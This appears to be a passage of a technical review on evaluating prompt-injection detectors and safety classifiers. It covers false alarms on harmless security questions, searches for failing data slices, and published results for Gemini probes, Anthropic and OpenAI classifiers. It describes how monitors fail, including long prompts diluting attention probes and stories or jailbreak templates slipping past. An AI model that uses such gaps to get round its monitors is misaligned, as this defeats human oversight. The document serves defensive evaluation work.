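Shire and Kim trained three detectors on the benchmark's training data: a logistic regression on word frequencies and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They trained each detector five times with different random seeds. The table gives average results at a threshold of 0.5, and every column after F1 is a false positive rate.

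| Detector | F1, test set | Test set | Hard harmless, external | Hard harmless, curated | Structural shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 96.6% | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 98.3% | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa | 98.8% | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% | 81.1% |

DeBERTa flagged about one in 80 harmless prompts in the test set, but nearly one in three of the external prompts about security. The logistic regression's readable weights show how this can happen. Words such as "disregard", "guidelines" and "system" strongly raise the predicted probability of an attack, but they also appear in legitimate questions. The regression gave an 85% probability of attack to a request for help making a legal research tool resistant to attack.

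The structural figures are so high partly because Shire and Kim started with prompts from the hard harmless set. They changed each prompt's format in three ways, such as wrapping it in JSON, a common data format. DeBERTa's false positive rate on the whole hard harmless set was already 38% before any change, so the new formats roughly doubled it.

The domain-shift set contains 250 harmless texts and 250 attacks for each of four fields, and the detectors failed on it in opposite ways. DistilBERT's recall fell to 0.435 on code, where it flagged only 2.9% of harmless items. On legal text, the logistic regression still caught 96.8% of attacks, but its false positive rate rose to 0.252, compared with 0.012 or less in the other three fields. DistilBERT's average false positive rate on legal text was about the same, but it varied so much between seeds that the average is a poor guide to any one trained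 model. A company could not tell from a single F1 for the whole set, 88.9% for DistilBERT, whether to expect missed attacks or blocked customers.

Both language models did well on the other two stress sets, catching about 99% of the obfuscated attacks and at least 95.8% of every attack type. But the training data contained the same kinds of obfuscation, so this result does not show how the detectors would handle unfamiliar ones.

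### Could a better threshold have helped?

Developers would not necessarily use a threshold of 0.5 in practice, so Shire and Kim also selected the threshold with the highest F1 on the validation set and kept it fixed for every other set. With that threshold, DeBERTa's false positive rate on the external prompts was 32.8%, slightly higher than at 0.5.

The selected threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across DeBERTa's five seeds, but F1 on the test set barely changed. Most prompts score close to 0 or 1, so a wide range of thresholds gives almost the same decisions. In one of the five runs, 63% of the hard harmless prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more, so the model was confident in most of its false alarms.

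They then tried every threshold to find one with an F1 of at least 95% on the test set and a false positive rate of at most 10% on the external prompts. None of the three detectors met both targets with any seed. Among thresholds that met the F1 target, the lowest average false positive rates were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the logistic regression and 27.7% for DistilBERT. Recalibrating the scores without changing their order would not change this result.

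DistilBERT could get its false positive rate below 10% on the hard harmless set as a whole, but only with a threshold chosen using that set's labels, and at that threshold it missed about 21% of attacks.

This result covers only the detectors that Shire and Kim trained. A ready-made detector from ProtectAI flagged 8.3% of the external prompts at its default threshold, with an F1 of 90.4%. It flagged 41.0% of the curated ones. Two general safety classifiers, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B, also raised fewer false alarms on the hard harmless set than the three trained detectors. Shire and Kim take this as evidence that specialised training on injections causes over-blocking. The evidence is weak because these two classifiers caught only 37% and 42% of attacks, and a classifier that flags less will usually raise fewer false alarms.

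Shire and Kim recommend putting security-related harmless prompts into the validation data, so that developers at least notice the problem when they set a threshold. WILDS does something similar with some of its datasets. In its wildlife photo dataset, for example, the training, validation and test images come from different cameras, so model selection takes unfamiliar cameras into account.

### Why extra training fixed only the curated prompts

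If a detector confuses security questions with attacks, an obvious remedy is to train it on more security questions labelled harmless. Shire and Kim added 419 such prompts, known as hard negatives, which they had also curated and which did not overlap with the test data. The table shows false positive rates before and after this addition.

| | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
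|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| External | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

False alarms on the curated prompts almost disappeared. On the external prompts, DeBERTa did not improve, and DistilBERT's improvement was within the range expected from differences between seeds. F1 on the ordinary test set stayed the same, so neither result could have been detected from it. Using 100, 200 or 300 extra prompts instead of 419 made no clear difference to the false alarm rate on the external prompts.

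This probably happened because the new training prompts resembled the curated test prompts in style as well as topic. A detector could learn to treat that style as harmless without learning to distinguish a discussion of an attack from an attack. Users of public chatbots wrote their questions in many other styles.

To see what made the external prompts difficult, Shire and Kim marked those containing an explicit instruction, such as a request to act as a certain character. DeBERTa flagged 59% of these and 25% of the others. It also flagged 37% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations that contributed no harmless training data, compared with 18% and 5% of prompts from two collections that had contributed paraphrased prompts to the training data. In a statistical analysis, wording and source each had an effect after controlling for the other, and wording had the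 larger effect. The effect of source is consistent with the drops that Fomin found when he left whole datasets out of training, although Shire and Kim did not retrain their detectors without each source.

Another possible cause is the detectors' training data. GPT-4o mini had reworded every harmless training prompt, but about half of the attacks came directly from public datasets, apparently in their original wording. A detector might therefore have learned to treat unpolished human writing as a sign of an attack. This can't fully explain the result, because the detectors flagged hardly any of the medical and financial texts, which also came from outside collections.

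Extra training data written by a language model can improve results on outside tests. Pham and colleagues had a model rewrite each of 1,000 safety cases as a conversation, an agent's log and a log of several agents. Training the small Qwen3Guard model on these raised its F1 on ATBench, a benchmark built by other researchers, from 9.8% to 66.4%. The original model had seen mainly prompts and replies, so agent logs of any kind added much that it had not seen. Shire and Kim's detectors already had thousands of harmless prompts, and 419 more in one style added little variety. Neither team tried adding harmless training examples from public conversations similar to the external prompts, which would be the most direct remedy.

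### Who chooses the slices?

Critics can object that a slice chosen in advance only tests for failures people already suspected. Results on CivilComments provide some evidence for this objection. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) increased the number of slices from 16 to 72 by adding slices for pairs of groups, such as comments that mention both women and Muslims. The worst-slice accuracy of every method fell, even for a method that had used the eight group labels in training. The comparison overstates the problem a little, because the 72 slices include the original 16, so the lowest score could not have risen, and because smaller slices have noisier scores.

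HateCheck's selection has a different bias. Röttger and colleagues left out topics on which people disagree, which made the labels reliable but excluded some of the material that moderators find hardest. They acknowledge that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness, and they recommend using the suite alongside held-out data from real posts. Their interviews partly answer the objection, because people who handle online hate every day know of failures that a classifier's developers might not think of. Interviewees also pointed out that the suite lacks abuse aimed at combinations of identities, such as Black women.

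### From stress rates to deployment rates

A false positive rate of 31% on security questions does not mean that a detector will block 31% of harmless traffic, and Shire and Kim say so themselves. But a stress rate becomes useful once a company knows how common that kind of input is. DeBERTa flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts and 31.4% of the external security prompts. If security questions make up 1% of a general chatbot's harmless traffic, the overall rate is

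0.99 × 1.2% + 0.01 × 31.4% = 1.5%.

For a support tool where security questions make up 30% of inputs, the false positive rate is 10.3%. If one input in a thousand is an attack, precision would be about 6% for the general chatbot and about 1% for the support tool. The calculation assumes that the company's security questions resemble those in the slice, which the company can check by labelling a few hundred of them.

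### Slices as training targets

Once a slice is public, developers can train on examples like it, and they may do so in good faith. Röttger and colleagues themselves suggest writing new training cases that resemble the tests a classifier failed, though they warn that these additions could introduce other biases. But the slice then no longer measures the weakness it was designed to expose. After Shire and Kim's extra training, DeBERTa's over-blocking would have looked solved if they had tested it only on the curated prompts.

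GPT-HateCheck is a published successor to HateCheck, with cases written by a language model. Machlovi and colleagues fine-tuned their own classifier on a tenth of it, which was enough for the classifier to do about as well on the rest as the leading moderation models. Those models had an average macro F1 of 92%. On a collection of real tweets, however, Llama Guard and OpenAI's service scored only 66% and 65%.

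Machlovi and colleagues suspect that the leading models have overfitted to machine-written test data, but they do not show that any of the models trained on such data. There are simpler explanations. The machine-written cases may be easier, and labels on real posts are often doubtful. For example, one tweet labelled unsafe in Machlovi and colleagues' dataset is about eating yellow snow as a child.

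Developers can guard against this by preparing two slices with the same property from different sources. They use one to diagnose problems and decide what training data to add, and keep the other locked until development is finished. If the error rate falls on both, the classifier has probably improved. If it falls only on the first, as it did for DeBERTa, the classifier has mostly learned features specific to that slice.

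## Searching for failing slices not known in advance

Evaluators can plan a slice only around a weakness they already suspect. To find other weaknesses, they can start from the classifier's errors and look for what the misclassified items have in common.

### Hidden stratification

The label "harmful" covers many kinds of text, and a filter may fail on a kind that nobody has labelled separately. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this problem hidden stratification.

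Their main example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which can be fatal if untreated. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. A radiologist looked through an existing classifier's errors on a public collection of chest X-rays and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the test cases as having a drain or not. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, compared with 0.87 overall. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients who were already being treated. (The three figures can't all use the same labels and comparison images, because the overall AUC would then be 0.91.)

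For hip fractures, the researchers listed the subtypes before labelling the test set by subtype. A classifier with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. With so few subtle fractures, the true miss rate for them could be from about 3% to 25%.

A list of subtypes covers only what its author thinks of, and reading errors works only if the reader notices the pattern. Both methods also take a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried to automate part of the search.

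### Enumerating combinations of attributes

One approach is to go through every combination of recorded attributes. For the chatbot filter, these might be language, topic, length and source. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, describe an algorithm with these steps:

1. Sort every attribute into categories, such as length bands, and mark each item that the classifier got wrong.
2. Count the items and errors for each category. Discard categories that have no errors or are too small (by default, under 32 items or 1% of the data, whichever is larger).
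3. Combine the remaining slices into narrower ones, such as "Spanish and under 20 words".
4. Discard combinations that cannot reach the top of the list. A combination never has more items or errors than the slices it came from, which limits its possible score.
5. Score the others, keep the highest-scoring ones and return to step 3 until no combinations are left.

The score rewards a high error rate and penalises small size:

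score = α × (slice error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (total items / slice items − 1).

Most of the paper's experiments set α to 0.95. Suppose the filter mislabels 5% of 10,000 prompts overall but 30% of the prompts in a slice of 500. The slice's score is 0.95 × (30/5 − 1) − 0.05 × (10,000/500 − 1) = 3.8. A slice of 100 with the same 30% error rate scores −0.2, and the algorithm never reports slices with negative scores. At an α of 0.5 or less, no slice can score above zero, however high its error rate.

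*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier system, Slice Finder, which tests whether a slice's errors are significantly worse than those on the rest of the data and whether the difference is large enough to matter. The system does not divide a slice further once it qualifies. This keeps the results short and readable, but Sagadeeva and Boehm object that it can hide a smaller slice with a much higher error rate. In a test on census data, the largest slice Slice Finder reported was married people, who made up almost half of the dataset.

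Neither method can find a weakness that the attributes do not describe. If the X-ray records have no field for chest drains, combining the other fields may not isolate the untreated patients. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a study of medical imaging, notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the available metadata. Annotating more attributes helps, and *HiBug2* (2025) describes how to enumerate over such annotations. A language model could tag prompts cheaply, but someone still has to choose the tags.

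### Clustering errors in an embedding space

The other main approach needs no recorded attributes. It uses embeddings, which represent each item as a list of numbers so that similar items lie close together. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, proposed a method with three steps:

1. **Embed.** A model trained on inputs paired with text places the items and a large collection of phrases in the same space.
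2. **Slice.** A statistical model divides the items into groups with similar embeddings, labels and predictions. One group might consist mostly of false positives on similar images.
3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in a group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and selects the phrase that best matches the remainder.

The method needs labelled items, the classifier's predictions and a suitable embedding, but no access to the classifier's internals. For a filter that reads prompts, an ordinary text embedding could represent both the items and the phrases.

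Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases, each with a known slice on which a classifier did badly. They created these weaknesses by making a subtype rare, linking the label to an irrelevant feature or corrupting some labels. Domino found the slice in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first named the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool can give a false sense of security.

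The choice of embedding affects which slices a search finds. For classifiers trained on photographs, general-purpose embeddings gave much better results than the classifier's own activations. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on an irrelevant feature, probably because its activations then contained that feature. This may explain why Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' study had mixed results when it clustered X-rays by the classifier's own features. Among pneumothorax cases, 17% in the high-error cluster had chest drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters barely separated the known subtypes.

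*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how an image was taken. An embedding may therefore leave out the property that causes the errors. Similarly, a text embedding that mainly captures topic could place a prompt with unusual spacing next to its ordinary version, so clustering would not separate them.

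### The worst of 200 slices

Both approaches examine many groups and report the worst, which tends to look worse than it is. Suppose a filter's true error rate is 10% on every kind of prompt, and a search compares 200 separate slices of 50 prompts each. The number of errors in a slice, X, follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 5. The probability that one given slice has at least 11 errors, or 22%, is only 0.94%. For the worst of the 200 slices, it is

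P(at least 11 errors) = 1 − P(X ≤ 10)²⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.99065²⁰⁰ = 84.7%.

The worst slice has a median of 11 errors and an average error rate of 23.1%, but on fresh prompts of the same kind, the error rate would average 10%. A developer who saw only the first result would probably conclude that the filter made errors twice as often on that kind of prompt, and might collect training data to fix a problem that does not exist.

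Real searches can examine far more than 200 slices. On a census dataset with 2.5 million rows, SliceLine evaluated about 39,000 combinations of two or three attributes. These overlap, so they offer fewer independent chances for a false alarm than 39,000 separate slices would. Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely because the minimum slice size is typically large and people inspect the results. That is reasonable for the census data, where the default minimum is about 24,600 items, but the default is only 32 for a safety test set of 3,200 prompts or fewer.

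Slice Finder limits false discoveries with alpha-investing. The system starts with an allowance for false positives, risks all of it on each test, and gains more whenever a slice proves significant. A simpler correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of slices. With 200 slices of 50 prompts each, a slice then needs at least 15 errors to count as significant, but a slice with a true error rate of 22% would have that many only 12% of the time.

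### Confirming a slice on untouched data

Evaluators can avoid much of this loss by searching one part of the data and testing only the best few candidate slices on another. If they test one candidate on 50 fresh prompts, ten errors are enough for significance at the 5% level, and a slice with a true error rate of 22% would reach ten errors 69% of the time. If they test five candidates at the 1% level each, a slice needs 11 errors, and the chance of detection falls to 56%. However, the slice must first appear among the candidates, and splitting the data leaves less for the search.

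The confirmation data serve as a locked holdout for the slices. They can also be the locked holdout for the classifier if the search used other data. If evaluators search the locked holdout itself after the final test, the overall score remains valid, but any slices they find are only suspected failures until confirmed on new items.

Evaluators also have to fix the slice's description before they look at the new results. An enumerated slice already has an exact rule, but a cluster is harder to apply to new data because a description like "indirect requests" lets evaluators choose which prompts fit. Domino avoids this by assigning new items to groups with a fixed function of the item and its label. If the function also used the classifier's predictions, it could put the new errors into one group and make any slice look bad.

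Each family of related prompts should stay on one side of the split, as in PIDS-Bench. Otherwise, an accidental pattern in the search data will probably reappear in the confirmation data.

### Decoy properties

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, combine a holdout with an estimate of the size of accidental patterns. Their procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties and divides the data into a discovery half and a holdout half. For each property, it calculates the difference in error rate between items with and without it. It then shuffles each property's yes/no values among the items to create decoy properties, whose differences in error rate can arise only by chance.

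If L is the number of real properties and K the number of decoys, the estimated share of false findings at a given cutoff is

(L / K) × decoys above the cutoff / real properties above the cutoff.

JANUS chooses the lowest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It confirms a property if the holdout shows a difference of at least ten percentage points in the same direction, with enough items in both groups.

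Repantis and colleagues applied the procedure to answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. In a controlled test, the model had to look up codes in linked tables, and the researchers made some questions require more lookups than others. The other two tests used samples from public question-answering benchmarks.

| Audit | Questions | Wrong answers | Properties tested | Selected in discovery half | Confirmed |
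|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled lookups | 160 | 58 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 66 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 59 | 41 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the six confirmed properties involved long chains of lookups, so those five probably reflect one weakness. The model was wrong on 65% of questions with a long chain and 7.5% of the others.

In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had a difference of at least ten points in the discovery half. Only one exceeded the 95th percentile of the decoys, and its difference shrank from 36 points in the discovery half to 5 in the holdout. SliceLine, applied to the same benchmark results, found groups with error rates of 85% to 93%, compared with 51% overall. Someone who saw only that output could easily have started explaining unconfirmed patterns.

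The decoys had no clear advantage over the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, which selected the same six properties and none on the public benchmarks. In simulations of LongBench v2 without any real pattern, JANUS confirmed at least one property 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. One reason is that 100 decoys are few for 41 properties. If all 141 differences are due to chance, the largest belongs to a real property about 29% of the time, and JANUS then selects it. Using 1,000 decoys cut the rate of false confirmations to 3.7%. The holdout check reduced false reports by more than half for both methods.

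The two empty results do not mean that the model's errors were random. In simulations with the same sample sizes, JANUS confirmed a true ten-point difference less than 4% of the time. For JANUS to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference, it had to be about 36 points in the first two audits and 46 in the third.

### What changes for safety classifiers

None of these slice-search studies tested a safety classifier. They cover medical images, photographs, brain recordings, income and fraud data, and question answering. Shire and Kim compared security prompts with and without an explicit instruction, which resembles one step of such a search, but they chose that property themselves.

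A search for failing slices of a safety classifier should treat harmful and harmless items separately. Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful prompts and flags 2% of harmless ones, whatever the topic. A topic with only harmful prompts would have five times the error rate of a topic with only harmless ones, and a search over all errors would report the harmful topic as a weakness.

Separating the labels makes the slices smaller. If evaluators split a test set of 1,000 harmful prompts in half, a subtype that makes up 5% of the prompts has about 25 in each half. If the normal miss rate is 10%, evaluators need at least six misses out of 25 to confirm at the 5% significance level that the subtype's rate is higher. They would see that many 81% of the time if the subtype's true miss rate were 30%, but only 38% of the time if it were 20%.

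Evaluators can often get a better test by searching all the existing development data for prompts that fit the description and then collecting new ones. One hundred new prompts would let them estimate the miss rate much more precisely than the 25 in reserve. The new prompts should come from the same sources as the originals, because a high miss rate on prompts from a new source could be due to the source instead of the subtype.

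## What developers report about the classifiers they build

Companies that run safety classifiers can test them on prompts from real users, which outside researchers rarely have. These companies also know which decisions their test data influenced. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have published test results for their own classifiers, in very different amounts of detail.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

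In January 2026, Google DeepMind published a study of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from the middle layer of Gemini, the company's main language model. The findings informed the probes that now monitor Gemini in public use. The researchers expected real inputs to differ from the training data, so they measured errors on nine slices and used four of them only for testing.

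| Slice | Error measured | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday short prompts | False positives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless questions about security | False positives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless conversations about security | False positives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long harmless coding prompts | False positives | No | No | Yes |
| Short attack requests | Misses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
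| Conversations that turn into attack requests | Misses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long prompts with an attack request | Misses | No | No | Yes |
| Attack requests with known jailbreaks | Misses | No | No | Yes |
| Attack requests rewritten as stories | Misses | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and even slices with the same name differ between them. The everyday training prompts include traffic from one Google product, while those for validation and testing include traffic from another. All the test prompts are about coding, and none of the validation prompts are. The researchers therefore could not tune a threshold to the kind of traffic they would test it on.

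The long harmless prompts average over 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers left long prompts out of training because of the expense, and a comparison probe trained on them cost 22 times as much. They made the long attack prompts by adding large amounts of open-source code to harmful requests. They excluded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attack prompts from the test because those prompts contained requests that also appeared in the short training data, which a probe could have recognised.

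The table shows error rates for two probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers instructed to classify the prompts.

| Slice | Plain attention probe | Featured probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False positive rates* | | | |
| Everyday short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Security conversations | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
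| Long harmless prompts | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| *Miss rates* | | | |
| Short attack requests | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attack conversations | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Long attack prompts | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Stories | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| **Weighted test error** | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The plain attention probe averages a value computed for each token, giving more weight to tokens that look relevant. In a long prompt, the many irrelevant tokens together outweigh the relevant ones. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens, each with 150 times the weight of an ordinary token. The request accounts for 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but less than 2% in a prompt of 900,000.

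The featured probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest window average, so additional text can't dilute the request. But taking the maximum also gives a long harmless prompt more chances to score high. One probe that used the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack prompt but also flagged 82% of the long harmless ones.

### How a miss rate of 88% becomes a test error of 3.5%

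The weighted test error is an average over the nine slices:

test error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights.

According to the study, false positive rates have a weight of 50 on the everyday and long harmless prompts and 2 on the two security slices, while every miss rate has a weight of 5. The researchers chose a high weight for everyday prompts because attacks are rare and they wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary traffic. The plain attention probe's five miss rates add up to 179.56, so its test error should be

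(50 × 0.3 + 50 × 0.0 + 2 × 13.35 + 5 × 179.56) / 129 = 7.3%.

The study lists a weight of 5 for misses, but its main results fit a weight of 2. That weight gives one classifier a test error of 3.5%, compared with the reported 3.53%, and reproduces the test errors of the other 15 apart from rounding. An appendix has results for an earlier weighting with a stated weight of 1 for misses, but those figures fit a weight of 0.4. In both cases, misses counted for two-fifths of the stated weight, and the study doesn't explain the difference. With the stated weight of 5 and the same thresholds, the plain attention probe would fall from ninth to twelfth place.

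With a weight of 2, missing every long attack prompt raises the test error only as much as flagging 4% of everyday prompts. This may be a reasonable tradeoff while long attacks are rare, but a user who discovered the weakness could put every request in a long prompt.

The weighting also affects whether probes appear better than language models. The researchers raised the weight of misses after seeing very high miss rates, and they published the results for both weightings. The featured probe had a test error of 0.88% under the earlier weighting, compared with 1.32% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lower error under the later weighting. The researchers still claim that a variant of the featured probe outperforms all the language models, but two Gemini models have lower test errors in the main results.

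Some slices are too small to reveal small differences between classifiers. Nearly all the published miss rates on long attack prompts are multiples of 1/231, which suggests that the test used 231 prompts, although the study lists a sample size of 1,718. With 231 prompts, the plain attention probe's miss rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is too small to cast doubt on its failure. The false-positive rates on harmless security conversations are consistent with a sample of 61, with the plain attention probe flagging two and the featured probe flagging seven. That difference could easily be due to chance.

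### How locked were the Gemini test data?

The researchers trained each type of probe 100 times with different random seeds, then used validation data to choose the best seed and the threshold. They calculated that choosing the seed by its test error instead would have lowered the average test error across ten types of probe by 1.4 points, and lowered the error for one type from 2.5% to 1.7%. Some of that improvement would have been real, since some seeds produce better probes, but the rest would have been luck from picking the lowest of 100 test errors.

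The developers were less strict with other choices. They picked the featured probe after comparing test errors, but they passed over a variant with a lower test error because its results varied more between seeds. Any bias from this choice is therefore probably small.

The researchers also tested a cascade, in which a probe sends uncertain prompts to a language model for a second classification. They varied its thresholds on the test data and reported the results, arguing that they were adjusting only one parameter. Theory largely supports this argument. For a fixed probe, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a margin of error that covers the miss rate at every threshold at once and is no wider than Hoeffding's margin for a single threshold. The guarantee for a cascade is somewhat weaker because the general version has two thresholds and its errors also depend on the language model.

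A more serious concern is that the automated search for better probes may have inflated the winning design's scores on long prompts. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs, and its feedback included some long-prompt data that the main experiments reserve for testing. The researchers argue that this did not significantly contaminate the results, because the winning design also did well on public datasets with a different language model. But the plain attention probe did just as well on those datasets (both had a median AUC of 0.983), and it missed 88% of the long attack prompts. Good results on the public datasets therefore cannot show whether the search inflated the winning design's long-prompt scores.

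The search also overfitted to its validation data. Test errors fell less than validation errors, and the researchers believe a large early improvement came partly from designs that happened to get good seeds. They reduced the noise from seeds by averaging each design's results over several of them.

The error bars for probes and language models are hard to compare. Those for probes show how much the result would vary with a new set of 100 seeds, while those for language models show the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts. The probes' error bars therefore leave out the uncertainty from small slices.

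### Anthropic's classifiers that reuse a chatbot's computation

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) tested two ways to detect requests for help with biological weapons without running a large separate classifier on every prompt. One used probes on the chatbot's own activations, and the other used copies of the chatbot with only the last layer or layers retrained. The validation results were a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar data.

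The training data were about 70,000 prompts written by Claude models, half of them harmful. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were made by applying changes such as translation or a jailbreak template to a fixed set of dangerous questions. Some of these types of change were absent from training. The other 2,500 came from red-teamers who had obtained a harmful answer while attacking a different set of defences. The harmless test data included OR-bench, a public collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, so the researchers expected more false alarms than on ordinary traffic.

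Their main measure was a version of AUC that concentrates on low false positive rates. Scaled so that a perfect classifier scores 1, it is

log-space AUC = (1 / ln 100) × ∫ R(F) dF / F, for F from 0.001 to 0.1,

where R(F) is the recall at a false positive rate of F. The range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. Take a classifier that catches nothing until its false positive rate reaches 1% and everything after that. Its ordinary AUC is 0.99, but its log-space AUC is 0.5. The second figure is more informative for a company that cannot accept a false positive rate above 1%.

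By this measure, retraining one layer of the largest model worked slightly better than a separate classifier that would have added about 25% to the chatbot's computation. The best probes, which added very little computation, performed between separate classifiers that added about 2% and 9%.

Cunningham and colleagues measured validation loss by averaging each classifier's loss, the quantity that training minimises, over the last 100 batches of training data. The partly retrained models had losses similar to those of much smaller separate classifiers that did far worse on the test data. A team choosing by validation loss would have rejected the better classifiers. The researchers suggest that the larger underlying model helped with unfamiliar prompts, an advantage that did not show on familiar ones.

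This is plausible, but the comparison changes the measure as well as the data. Loss depends on how well calibrated the scores are on all prompts, while log-space AUC depends only on their order at low false positive rates, so a model could have a poor loss and a good log-space AUC on the same data. Calculating log-space AUC on held-out prompts from the training sources would have distinguished between the two explanations.

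The test set was not fully locked either. For the partly retrained models, the researchers set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) using a rule that had nearly maximised test performance in early experiments. Any bias from this would favour these models over the separate classifiers, though one simple rule is unlikely to account for a large difference.

The study also combines its two sources of harmful prompts into one score, so a reader cannot tell whether a classifier did worse on the red-team prompts than on the transformed questions. A separate score for the red-team prompts would still have limits, because red-teamers wrote them to attack other classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues say that red-teamers would have to attack the new classifiers directly before anyone relied on them.

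### OpenAI's public and private test data

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of OpenAI's moderation service, which other companies use to check text for harmful content. OpenAI has tested the service on both public and private data from the start. For privacy and legal reasons, the developers could not publish their test set of real traffic, so they reported results on public text that they had labelled under the same policy.

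One of their experiments shows how much public data can differ from real traffic. They trained classifiers on three mixtures of data and tested each on the same set of production traffic. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Category | About 90,000 public examples | With 69,000 synthetic examples added | With 60,000 production examples also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
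| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

The production examples helped far more than a larger number of synthetic ones, so the amount of training data cannot explain the improvement. The researchers note that production texts were usually much longer than the public ones, many of which came from Twitter or Wikipedia.

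These figures are not directly comparable with the published results on public text, where the classifier scored 0.807 for self-harm, because the share of harmful examples probably differed between the two test sets. The production set, with about 5,500 texts, was also small for measuring rare harms. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.09% of randomly selected traffic, so a random sample of that size would contain about five cases. If the researchers added more self-harm cases, the score is more precise but no longer describes ordinary traffic.

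The developers also acknowledged that only about 5% of the training data were in languages other than English, and that they had not rigorously tested the classifier on non-English text.

A newer model, omni-moderation, accepts images as well as text. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for 13 categories of harm, ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. All the figures are for text, although the model also checks images for six of the categories. The document gives no error rates at the thresholds the service uses, so customers cannot use it to estimate how many harmless posts the service would block. It mentions improved accuracy in 40 languages but gives no scores by language.

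The document refers to the public test set from 2022 and several other public datasets, but does not state which of them produced the 13 scores. If the scores come from the 2022 set, the new model scored higher in five of the eight categories that both models cover (harassment rose from 0.619 to 0.832) and up to 0.02 lower in the other three. The 2022 policy had no categories for the remaining five of the 13, which include advice on illegal acts, so scoring them would have required labels that the document does not describe. The 2022 set had been public for two years when OpenAI tested the new model, so its texts could have entered training data.

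OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers gpt-oss-safeguard, two freely downloadable models that classify text according to a written policy supplied as input. The report compares them with other OpenAI models on one internal test set and two public ones.

| Model | Internal set, accuracy | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
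| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal model) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

In the internal test, the models applied several policies to each text, and an answer counted as correct only if it had the right label for every policy. A low score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of policies, which the report does not give. If errors on different policies were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies and 93% with ten. The report also omits the size of the internal set, its sources and its share of harmful texts.

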